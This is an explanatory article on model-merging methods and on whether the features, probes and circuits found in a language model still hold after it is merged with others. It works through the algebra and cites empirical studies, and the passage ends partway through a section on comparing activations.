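# Do Interpretable Features and Circuits Persist Through Model Merging?

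## Model merging, features, probes and circuits

Model merging makes a new neural network by combining the weights (the numbers learned in training) of two or more networks with the same architecture, usually without further training. The merged model has as many weights as each original, so it takes no more compute to run. Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of the input a network represents and which of its parts carry out which task. Researchers usually do this work on one model, and their findings may or may not hold for a merged model made from it.

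Suppose a safety team has spent months on an openly available language model. It has a dictionary of several thousand labelled features and a set of probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to flag conversations about weapons. Someone else merges the model with two others and publishes the result, and a customer wants to deploy it. The team must decide whether its probes and dictionary still work on the merged model.

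Merges are common enough for this question to come up. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presents a free merging library that runs even on a laptop without a graphics processor, and reports that people have made thousands of models with it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. But fewer than 30% of the models on the site name their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), so a team using a merged model may not know everything that went into it.

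### How merging works

Most merging of language models starts from parents that were fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data) from the same base model. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) treat this shared base as the most critical condition for success. One reason is that the hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch therefore have unrelated orderings, and averaging them mixes units that do different jobs, whereas fine-tunes of one base largely keep its ordering. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), also covers networks with different starting points, which must be aligned first.

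The basic quantity is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ the list for parent $i$, the task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the parents:

$$\theta_m = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

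Putting $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i$ into this gives $\theta_m = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$. An even average of two parents is thus the base plus half of each parent's change. Task arithmetic drops the requirement that the shares sum to one and scales the whole sum instead:

$$\theta_m = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

With one task vector and $\lambda = 1$, this returns the fine-tuned model itself. With several task vectors, Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data. Their image classifiers built from two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. They also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, which is the usual explanation for why they interfere with each other so little.

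Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) joins two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ for the angle between the two weight vectors and $t$ for the position along the arc, from 0 at parent A to 1 at parent B:

$$\theta_m = \frac{\theta_A \sin(\Omega - t\,\Omega) + \theta_B \sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

SLERP is meant to avoid the shrinkage that occurs when two vectors pointing different ways are averaged. Song and Zheng write that SLERP holds the length constant, which is true only if both parents have the same length. For light fine-tunes of one base model, the correction is also tiny, because their full weight vectors point almost the same way and SLERP approaches the linear average as the angle $\Omega$ between them approaches zero. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and the linear and SLERP merges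 scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tries to stop parents from cancelling each other out. It has three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (the top 20% in the default recipe) and reset the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up what remains of the parents' changes and take the sign of the total.
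3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, scale the result and add it to the base.

TIES elects the sign for each weight by the total size of the positive and negative changes, not by the number of parents on each side. Suppose three parents have changed a weight by +0.2, +0.3 and −0.6, and all three changes survive trimming. They sum to −0.1, so TIES elects the negative sign, and the merged change before scaling is −0.6. This keeps one parent's change and discards the other two, whereas a plain average would be near zero. The merged model still performs worse than the separate fine-tunes. On a set of language tasks, the best TIES merge of T5-large models averaged 76.9, compared with 88.8 for the fine-tunes.

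DARE, short for "drop and rescale", was introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its size. The resulting vectors are then merged using another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES (called DARE-TIES). Rescaling makes up for the dropped entries on average, so the expected output of a linear layer stays the same. But a published merge uses only one random draw, so its output can differ from that average. Yu and colleagues could often remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in performance. This worked when fine-tuning had changed weights by no more than about 0.002, but failed after continued pre-training, where changes can reach about 0.03.

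That limit may explain a result in the MergeKit paper. Meditron had extensive further pre-training on medical text, and its DARE-TIES merge was the worst of the four on every benchmark, though Goddard and colleagues did not test the cause. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) likewise notes that linear averaging can beat DARE-TIES.

### Which methods work on language models

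The most systematic comparison is *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), the revised journal version of a preprint titled *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025). The researchers took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged random subsets of 2 to 10 fine-tunes, as well as all twelve, and scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks. The figures below are averages over the four models, and changes are in points of accuracy relative to the unmerged base.

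| Method | Merges of 4 that beat the base | Mean change | Merges of 12 that beat the base | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 88% | +0.50 | 100% | +1.02 |
| TIES | 85% | +0.14 | 75% | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 77% | +0.06 | 100% | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 58% | −2.55 | 100% | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | −1.75 | 0% | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 30% | −1.23 | 0% | −5.36 |

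Model Stock uses a point between the base and the average of the parents. The last three methods break the weight changes into their main directions and reshape those directions before or after adding them up. Each method can produce only one merge of all twelve fine-tunes per model, so the right-hand columns are based on four merges per method.

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, was the only one that Hitit and colleagues judged reliable, and its gain was about one point at most. In the preprint's abstract, they reported "significant performance drops" for the other methods, but in the journal version they report only that these methods typically bring no notable improvement. Both versions also compare merges with the best single fine-tune, but the journal version's comparison is hard to trust because, for each of the four models, some single fine-tunes score above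 the one listed as best.

These merges combined randomly chosen fine-tunes, some with conflicting aims. When the same researchers merged only mathematics and medicine models, the joint model did nearly as well as merges of models from a single field. They did not test SLERP or DARE.

Hitit and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the merged weights and the base model's weights, which may be more useful to the safety team than their main results. The distance was generally below 50 for task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, but ranged from 100 to more than 300 for TSV-Merge and Iso-C. A probe trained on the base model has a better chance of working after a merge by one of the first three methods, if only because the weights have changed less. Still, distance is a crude guide, since a small change in the wrong place could spoil a probe. Benchmark scores close to the base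 model's also do not show that the merged model's internals have stayed the same.

### Merges, adapter merges and fine-tunes

Developers also use "merging" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. Many of them fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weight matrices unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter, for them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapter is a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. An adapter merge computes $W_0 + BA$ once and saves the result as an ordinary model. Teklia's *Merge LORA weights*, a software documentation page, uses the word in this sense. Apart from rounding, the saved model behaves exactly as the base did with the adapter attached. It contains only one fine-tune, so there is no second parent to conflict with.

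Plain fine-tuning also yields a single task vector at full strength, but the vector is usually spread over all the weights instead of confined to a low-rank product. Merging several parents differs from both because it scales, trims or thins each task vector and puts the vectors into one network, where they can interact. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are roughly the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. The cross-term is the part of the activation that does not fit that sum, and it has no counterpart in an adapter merge or a fine-tune.

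A model's labels are not enough to determine which case it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists "adapter", "merge", "quantized" and "finetune" as relations to a base model. The site infers the relation, and uploaders can also set it themselves. The name of the merging algorithm is also unreliable. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a TIES merge of a vision-language model with one language model. This leaves a single task vector, so sign election, the central step of TIES, had no effect.

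The distinction matters because most of the available evidence on probes and features comes from fine-tunes and adapter merges, and it only partly applies to merges of several parents. Such a merge may disturb a tool less than a fine-tune does, because it often applies each change at half strength or below, but it may also disturb the tool more because of the other parents' changes.

### What the team's tools read

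A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual view, in which the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values. The values at a given layer are the model's activations there, written $h$. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this is about explosives". Researchers usually identify a feature with a direction, and the further $h$ extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

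Single entries of $h$ rarely stand for one property each, and a model seems to represent far more properties than $h$ has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull them apart. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

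ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the rebuilt $\hat h$ towards $h$ and penalises the sum of the entries in $z$, so that only a few are above zero for each token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction in the model's activations, and the feature "fires" when its entry in $z$ is above zero. People, or another model, label the features by looking at the texts on which they fire. This is the team's dictionary, whose encoder and decoder fit the activations of the model they were trained on and have not been adjusted to the merge.

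A linear probe is simpler. The team collects activations for labelled texts, such as weapons talk and harmless talk, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the first group and low for the second. A score above a chosen threshold sets off the alarm. A frozen probe is one that the team applies unchanged to a later model. A refitted probe has the same form, but the team trains it again on the later model's activations.

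A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers study circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a task. Typical components are attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A merge can alter either of the two pairs of weight matrices that Ferrando and colleagues describe in each head. One pair determines which earlier tokens the head reads, and the other determines what it then writes into the residual stream.

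Activation patching tests whether a component matters. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again while overwriting one head's output with its output from the Eiffel Tower run. Let $m$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The head's share in the answer is then

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

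A value near 1 means that patching this head alone is enough to switch the answer, and a value near 0 means that doing so changes little. In ablation, a related but cruder test, the researcher deletes the head's output or replaces it with its average, then measures how much worse the model performs.

### Four meanings of "persists"

With these tools in hand, "the feature survived the merge" can mean four things, each with its own test.

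| What persists | Test on the merged model |
|---|---|
| The information can still be decoded | Train a refitted probe and measure its accuracy on new examples |
| The old tool still reads it | Run the frozen probe, or the parent's SAE, without any change |
| The feature fires on the same inputs | Run parent and merge on the same texts and compare where the feature fires |
| The component has the same causal role | Patch or ablate it in both models and compare the effects on the output |

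An invented example with two-number activations shows how a frozen probe can fail after a merge while a refitted probe still works. In the parent, activations for weapons talk centre on (2, 0) and those for harmless talk on (−2, 0), with random scatter of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The team's probe uses only the first number and sorts about 98% of texts correctly. Suppose the merge rotates the line between the two centres by 80 degrees, moving them to about (0.35, 1.97) and (−0.35, −1.97). The distance between the centres is unchanged, so a probe refitted along the new line again gets 98%. The frozen probe still uses only the first number, on which the groups now almost coincide, and its accuracy falls to about 64%, not far above chance.

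The information has therefore persisted in the first sense and mostly not in the second. The dictionary has the same problem as the frozen probe: its "weapons" feature points along the old direction and may stop firing on texts that used to activate it. Whether the causal role has persisted depends on the later layers. If the merge has also turned the directions they read, the model can keep refusing weapons requests while the team's monitor misses many of them. If the later layers still read the old direction, they also receive a weak signal, and the model may stop refusing even though a refitted probe still works. Patching the activation along the new direction and checking whether the model refuses would distinguish these two cases.

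A real merge may not simply rotate the direction that represents a property. If the parents represent the property along different directions, averaging can weaken it instead, and refitting the probe then helps less. The frozen probe's score alone does not distinguish a harmless conversation from a harmful one that the merged model represents differently. To tell them apart, the team has to run labelled examples through the merged model.

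## What the mathematics of weight averaging predicts

A merge is arithmetic on weights, so the safety team can predict some of its effects before running the merged model. A few lines of algebra are enough for a single layer, neuron or attention head, but predictions for a whole network require further assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

### Why the parents need a common base

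Suppose two trained models have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Their weighted averages all lie on the straight line between them, and researchers can measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the average prediction error) at any point on that line. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, define the loss barrier as the furthest that the loss rises above a weighted average of the parents' own losses:

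$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[\mathcal L\big(t\theta_A+(1-t)\theta_B\big)-t\,\mathcal L(\theta_A)-(1-t)\,\mathcal L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Two models are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. An even merge is the point $t = 1/2$, so a low barrier means the merge predicts about as well as its parents do on average.

Independently trained models usually have a high barrier between them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, averaged pairs of separately trained Pythia language models and tested the merged models on Wikipedia text. For models with 1 billion weights, the barrier was 4.60. In the usual natural-log units, a barrier of that size multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 100.

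Weight averaging can fail when the parents' hidden units are ordered differently. In an invented example, a network has one input for French text ($F$), one for explosives ($E$), two hidden units, and an output for each topic. In parent A, unit 1 carries $F$ to the French output and unit 2 carries $E$ to the explosives output. Parent B does the same with the two units swapped. After an even average, each unit carries $(F+E)/2$ and each output takes half of each unit, so both outputs equal $(F+E)/2$. Both parents compute the same function, but the merged network's outputs no longer distinguish French text from explosives.

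*Git Re-Basin* (2022) showed that permuting the neurons of one network to match another's can create a low-loss straight path between the two, although this is much harder in narrow networks. Transformers also have other symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same. The most important one for probes is rotation of the residual stream. Once the normalisation layers are rewritten in an equivalent form, one can rotate the whole stream by a matrix $G$ and adjust every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's output. Two models could therefore behave identically but represent every feature along different directions, in which case a probe trained on one would not work on the other.

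Li and Shen matched the weights of the 1-billion-weight models as closely as possible, but this did not help, and the barrier was 4.75. They then transformed both models, training the alignment to lower the loss along the line between them, and the barrier fell to 0.23. It remained much higher for the 7-billion-weight OLMo models. A merge made this way is in neither parent's original coordinates, so the team would have to apply the same rotation to its probe before using it.

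Tran and colleagues fully re-initialised large language models and trained them separately. They found no low-loss line between the models, even after matching the weights, but they point out that an alignment may exist that their search missed. Li and Shen's results suggest that the search method matters, since their trained alignment succeeded where weight matching had failed.

Fine-tunes of one base model usually need no alignment. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear mode connectivity as common when models have been aligned or share an early part of their training. Fine-tunes share much more than the early part. As *Task Vector Descent* (2026) notes, they have a long optimisation history in common and differ only in the last update, which makes averaging more plausible but does not guarantee that any two of them will merge safely.

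Like a good benchmark score, a low barrier tells the team that the merged model probably works, but not that the team's probes do.

### How features vanish with depth

Qu and Horváth (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, studied how the damage from merging independently trained networks builds up from layer to layer. They split the activation at layer $l$ into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not:

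$$f^{(l)}(x) = \underbrace{f^{(l)}(x)-f^{(l)}(0)}_{\text{depends on the input}} + \underbrace{f^{(l)}(0)}_{\text{fixed offset}}$$

Their "feature" is the whole input-dependent part, not a single direction.

Averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller because positive and negative entries partly cancel. For instance, the average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either one. If every layer shrinks the signal by that factor, about 6% is left after eight layers. The biases, which are constants added at each layer, shrink less because those added near the end pass through few layers. They therefore make up a growing share of each layer's output, which depends less and less on the input. Qu and Horváth observed this in eight-layer linear networks trained on handwritten digits.

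They also merged two VGG16 image classifiers, each about 92% accurate on ten classes. Plain averaging gave 10% accuracy, which is chance. Permuting the neurons first raised this to 46.5%, and also rescaling the merged activations raised it to 84.7%. Some of the lost performance was therefore recoverable without retraining, which suggests that averaging had weakened much of the information rather than destroyed it.

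Language models should suffer less from this, for two reasons. First, transformers have residual connections, which carry earlier signals past each layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Both made the problem milder in Qu and Horváth's small networks. Second, and more importantly, the parent models share a base. An even merge keeps the base weights at full size and shrinks only the parents' changes, so features the base model already had should mostly survive, while features that only one parent learned are at greater risk.

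### From a linear layer to a neuron

For a single linear layer, averaging does exactly what one would hope. If parent $i$ computes $y_i = W_i x + b_i$ and the merging shares $\alpha_i$ sum to one, then

$$y_m = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i W_i\Big)x + \sum_i \alpha_i b_i = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

The merged output is the average of the parents' outputs. A linear probe's scores on this layer average in the same way, so a text that scores 3 in parent A and −1 in parent B scores 1 in an even merge. In task arithmetic, the output is the base model's output plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the parents' changes to it. TIES has no such rule, because it discards some of the changes.

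Even this average does not preserve what each parent did. In *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025) consider a merged matrix that treats each parent's main input directions exactly as that parent did. In general no such matrix exists, because there are more conditions than free parameters. They instead use a matrix that keeps the component along each parent's original output direction but lets the other parents add components to it. If the original component has length 1 and the others add 0.5 at right angles to it, the feature keeps its full strength along the original direction, but the combined output turns by about 27 degrees.

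The averaging rule also requires every model to receive the same input $x$. That holds at the first layer, but later layers receive activations that earlier merged layers have altered. The rule also fails wherever the network applies a nonlinear function. In a constructed example, one neuron has a bias of −0.6 and a ReLU, so it outputs its input minus 0.6, or zero if that is negative. For a certain text, it receives 1.0 in parent A and 0 in parent B.

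| | Input | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Parent B | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average of the two outputs | | | 0.2 |
| Even merge | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

The average of the outputs is 0.2, but the merged neuron outputs 0 because only half of the signal reaches it, which is below the threshold. If B's input stays at 0, the merged neuron fires only on texts that give A's neuron an input above 1.2, so it responds to fewer texts than A's did. It would fire on the original text if A's share of the average were above 0.6.

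Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their neurons would weaken sharply instead of switching off. But the team's sparse autoencoder has a ReLU in its encoder, usually with offsets that keep weak features at zero. The autoencoder can therefore give a feature zero activation even though the merged model still represents it at half strength.

### Why attention heads mix

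Attention heads multiply weight matrices together, which creates a problem that a linear layer does not have. With $h_m$ and $h_n$ for the activations at two tokens, a head's score for how much token $m$ should read from token $n$ is, apart from a fixed scale,

$$s_{mn} = h_m^\top W_Q W_K^\top h_n$$

Only the product of the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ affects the scores. Ordinary merging averages the two matrices separately, and for two parents this gives

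$$\bar W_Q \bar W_K^\top = \tfrac14\big(Q_A K_A^\top + Q_B K_B^\top + Q_A K_B^\top + Q_B K_A^\top\big)$$

The last two terms combine one parent's queries with the other's keys. Neither parent used these combinations, and nothing in training made them useful.

Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show that this can go wrong even when the parents' heads behave identically. Let one parent use $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and let the other use $W_Q R$ and $W_K R^{-\top}$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix. The second parent's product is $W_Q R R^{-1} W_K^\top$, which is the same as the first parent's. Averaging the factors separately gives

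$$\bar W_Q = \tfrac12 W_Q(I+R), \qquad \bar W_K = \tfrac12 W_K(I+R^{-\top})$$

and so the merged product is

$$\bar W_Q \bar W_K^\top = \tfrac14\, W_Q (I+R)(I+R^{-1}) W_K^\top$$

In the simplest case $R$ just multiplies everything by a number $c$. All the attention scores are then multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}$$

With $c = 1$ the parents have the same weights, and the factor is 1. With $c = 2$ it is $3 \times 1.5 / 4 = 1.125$, so the scores spread further apart and more of the head's attention goes to the highest-scoring tokens. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token's share of the attention rises from 88% to 90%. The factor grows without limit as $c$ increases.

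Maurya and colleagues consider only positive $c$, but the algebra also holds for negative values. With $c = -1$, the second parent's query and key matrices have the opposite sign from the first's. The signs cancel when the scores are computed, so both parents have the same scores. But averaging the parents' weights makes the merged head's queries and keys zero. Every score is then zero, and the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it.

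Most current language models use RoPE, which encodes token positions by rotating queries and keys. This rules out many choices of $R$, and Tran and colleagues worked out exactly which ones remain. They include multiplying by a number, so the cases $c = 2$ and $c = -1$ are possible in real architectures. RoPE does not restrict the value and output matrices, whose product determines what a head writes. The same derivation applies to them, and with $c = -1$ the merged head would write nothing.

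Fine-tunes of one base are very unlikely to differ in this way, because they start from the same matrices and training moves them only a little. Write parent A's matrices as $Q_0 + q_A$ and $K_0 + k_A$, where $q_A$ and $k_A$ are the changes from fine-tuning, and likewise for B. Expanding the products and subtracting the average of the parents' own products leaves

$$\bar W_Q \bar W_K^\top - \tfrac12\big(Q_AK_A^\top + Q_BK_B^\top\big) = -\tfrac14\,(q_A-q_B)(k_A-k_B)^\top$$

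The base matrices cancel, leaving an error that is a product of two differences. If fine-tuning changes each matrix by 1% of its size, the error is at most 0.01% of the product of the matrices' sizes. If the changes are 10%, the error is at most 1%. For independently trained parents, the differences are as large as the weights.

For close parents, the remaining effect is dilution. A change to the head that only one parent learned is about half as strong in an even merge. But even a small error can change which of two tokens gets more attention when their scores are nearly equal.

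Maurya and colleagues avoid the mixed terms by merging the products and then splitting the result into new query and key matrices. But a head with 128 internal dimensions can only represent products of rank 128 or less, and the average of two such products can have rank 256. The method must then either make the head wider or drop the smallest components, which may lose part of what the parents' heads did.

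### When task vectors add cleanly

Ideally, each task vector would have the same effect in the merged model as it has alone. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) describes a case where this holds exactly. The models are linear maps, and each fine-tune changes a separate set of output coordinates. Adding the task vectors then reproduces each parent's output on the coordinates its fine-tune changed.

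For nonlinear networks, Kumar and colleagues cite a condition from Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and suppose that no two of these sets overlap. The condition is

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_s \alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_t\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets}\end{cases}$$

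On mathematics questions, for example, the merge would behave as if it contained only the mathematics vector. This condition describes a successful merge but does not predict when one will occur. It is also least likely to hold where the team most needs it, such as on a weapons question disguised as a chemistry exercise in French, which may belong to several tasks at once.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, derive such a result from the training process, for a very small transformer. Each task is to decide between two labels according to which of two opposite token patterns is more frequent. Let $\rho$ be the overlap between the patterns of two tasks: zero if they are unrelated, positive if they are aligned, negative if they contradict each other. The merged model is $\theta_0+\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2$. For $\rho \ge 0$, it has a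 small error on both tasks if

$$\lambda \ge 1-\rho+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant, and if $\lambda$ is not too large. For contradictory tasks, they find no $\lambda$ that works for both. They prove two related results as well: subtracting a task vector can remove an unrelated or contradictory task, and a suitable sum of vectors can handle a new task whose pattern overlaps with the old ones.

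They tested the pattern on an image transformer classifying coloured digits as odd or even. With the best $\lambda$, merging lowered accuracy on the two tasks by 3 and 6 points when they were unrelated, and by 0 and 3 points when they were aligned. When the tasks were contradictory, with the link between colour and answer reversed in one of them, accuracy fell by 17 and 34 points. A parent that learned to refuse certain requests and another that learned to comply with them would also be a contradictory pair, so the theory gives no reason to expect both behaviours to survive.

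In both results, interference depends on what the tasks do, whereas the usual explanation for clean merging is that task vectors are nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal task vectors can still interfere, as a second constructed example shows. A neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of zero in the base model and a bias of −0.6. Parent A raises the first weight to 0.4, and parent B raises the second to 0.4. The task vectors are orthogonal because they change different weights. In each parent, the neuron receives 0.4, which is too little to overcome the bias, so it stays silent. Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ gives the merged neuron 0.8, so it outputs 0.2 on a text that leaves it silent in both parents.

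Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, confirm that orthogonality is a poor guide. They added task vectors to fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Over 30 ordered pairs of tasks, the angle between the task vectors barely predicted how much accuracy the receiving model lost (a correlation of 0.12). A forecast from derivatives did much better (0.75). If $z_A$ stands for the model's outputs on task A, adding task B's vector at strength $s$ gives

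$$z_A(\theta_A+s\,\tau_B)=z_A(\theta_A)+s\,J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B+\text{remainder}$$

$J_A$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the remainder were zero everywhere, $J_A$ would be constant and task vectors would add exactly.

Because the derivatives change, it matters where one takes them. In the image models, derivatives taken at the fine-tuned model gave much better forecasts than those taken at the base model, the natural choice because task vectors start there. At a strength of 0.2, Hidekel and Raviv found that the cosine between the forecast and the actual change in output (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions) was 0.95 with derivatives from the fine-tuned model and 0.12 with derivatives from the base model. Distance does not explain the difference, since derivatives taken at random points as far from the fine-tuned model as the base model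 is worked almost perfectly, while moving back along the model's own task vector ruined the forecast. The response to another task's vector had typically turned by 45 degrees within about the first twenty steps of fine-tuning.

The gap was narrower in small trials with LoRA fine-tunes of language models. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 at the fine-tuned model and 0.53 to 0.54 at the base. Complete merges of image models were harder to predict. One set of derivatives gave cosines of 0.67 to 0.79 across five merging methods, and using derivatives at two points along the path raised them to 0.96 to 0.99.

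This means a short distance between the merge and the base, such as Hitit and colleagues measured for task arithmetic and TIES, does not show that the parents' effects add up. As a check that takes little compute, the team could also differentiate its probe's score with respect to the weights, at the parent on which it trained the probe, and use the result to forecast how the score will change between that parent and the merge. Hidekel and Raviv forecast only outputs, so nobody yet knows how well this would work for probes.

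The assumptions behind these results differ a good deal in how well they fit language models.

| Result | Main assumptions | Do language models meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact addition for linear maps, from Kumar and colleagues | No nonlinear functions; each fine-tune changes its own output coordinates | No. They are nonlinear, and different tasks use the same output vocabulary |
| Separate tasks, also in Kumar and colleagues | Task inputs do not overlap; each vector affects only its own task's inputs | At best roughly, for very different tasks |
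| Small error on unrelated or aligned tasks, from Li and colleagues | One layer and one head; two-label tasks with one pattern each; small random starting weights; one parent at full strength; the query-key product is a single matrix | No. The last assumption also removes the mixed terms, and an even average has no parent at full strength |
| First-order forecast, from Hidekel and Raviv | The derivatives change little along the path | Often for small steps from a fine-tuned model; less so for a complete merge |

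None of these theorems guarantees that a particular feature or head will survive in a merged language model, but researchers can use them to decide what to look for.

### What experiments should find

The algebra leads to four predictions about merges of several parents. An adapter merge adds a single change at full strength, so it should show none of the predicted effects beyond those of the fine-tuning itself.

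The simplest prediction is that a feature only one parent learned will weaken to roughly that parent's share of the merge, which is half strength in an even merge of two and a quarter in an even merge of four. A feature that the base model had and no parent changed should keep its full strength. As one parent's share varies, the strength of a feature only that parent learned should follow something close to a straight line.

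Where there is a threshold, a feature's activation should instead stay at zero until the parent's share of the average passes a certain level, then rise, as with the neuron that needs more than 0.6 of parent A. Features that fire weakly in the parent should disappear first. Those that remain should fire on fewer texts, mainly the clearest cases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the parent should show this loss even where a refitted probe can still decode the information.

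If merging rotates a feature's direction, a refitted probe should measure a stronger feature than a frozen probe does. Suppose both parents represent a property at strength 1, along directions separated by an angle $\varphi$. Their average has strength $\cos(\varphi/2)$, which a probe refitted to the new direction can measure in full. A frozen probe along parent A's direction measures only $\cos^2(\varphi/2)$. The refitted and frozen probes measure 0.71 and 0.50 respectively at 90 degrees, and 0.50 and 0.25 at 120 degrees. If the feature has weakened without rotating, both probes measure the same strength.

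The last prediction is behaviour that neither parent had, such as a head that attends to a token both parents' heads ignored. To find it, researchers need to run four models on the same text: the base, the base with each task vector alone, and the base with both. The cross-term is whatever the separate contributions do not explain. For small updates, it should grow with the square of $\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ should halve each parent's contribution but cut the cross-term to a quarter. The work on Cross-Task Linearity found that features roughly add up, which suggests that the cross-term is often small. Even a small cross-term can make the team's monitor raise a false alarm or miss a real problem if it lies along the direction that the monitor reads.

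## Comparing and altering activations inside merged models

Most experiments on merged models compare whole activations rather than the individual features and heads that the predictions above are about. Researchers run a merged model and its parents on the same inputs and measure how far apart their activations are. Some also overwrite activations inside the merged model to find out which differences matter.

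### How far a merge moves from its parents

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, gave the gap between a merge and its parent the name "representation bias". They took eight fine-tunes of CLIP's image encoder, each for one task such as recognising car models, traffic signs or satellite images, and merged all eight. Let $h_m(x)$ and $h_t(x)$ be the last-layer activations of the merge and of the parent for task $t$, each with $k$ entries. Over $N$ test images, the representation bias is

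$$b_t=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_m(x_n)-h_t(x_n)\big\rVert_1$$

This is the average absolute difference per entry. (It has nothing to do with the constants added at each layer, which also go by the name of biases.)

Merges with a smaller representation bias were more accurate. Plain averaging had the largest bias and an average accuracy of 65.8%. Task arithmetic had a smaller bias and averaged 69.1%. AdaMerging, which learns a mixing coefficient for each parent and layer, had the smallest bias and averaged 80.1%. The parents averaged 90.5% on their own tasks.

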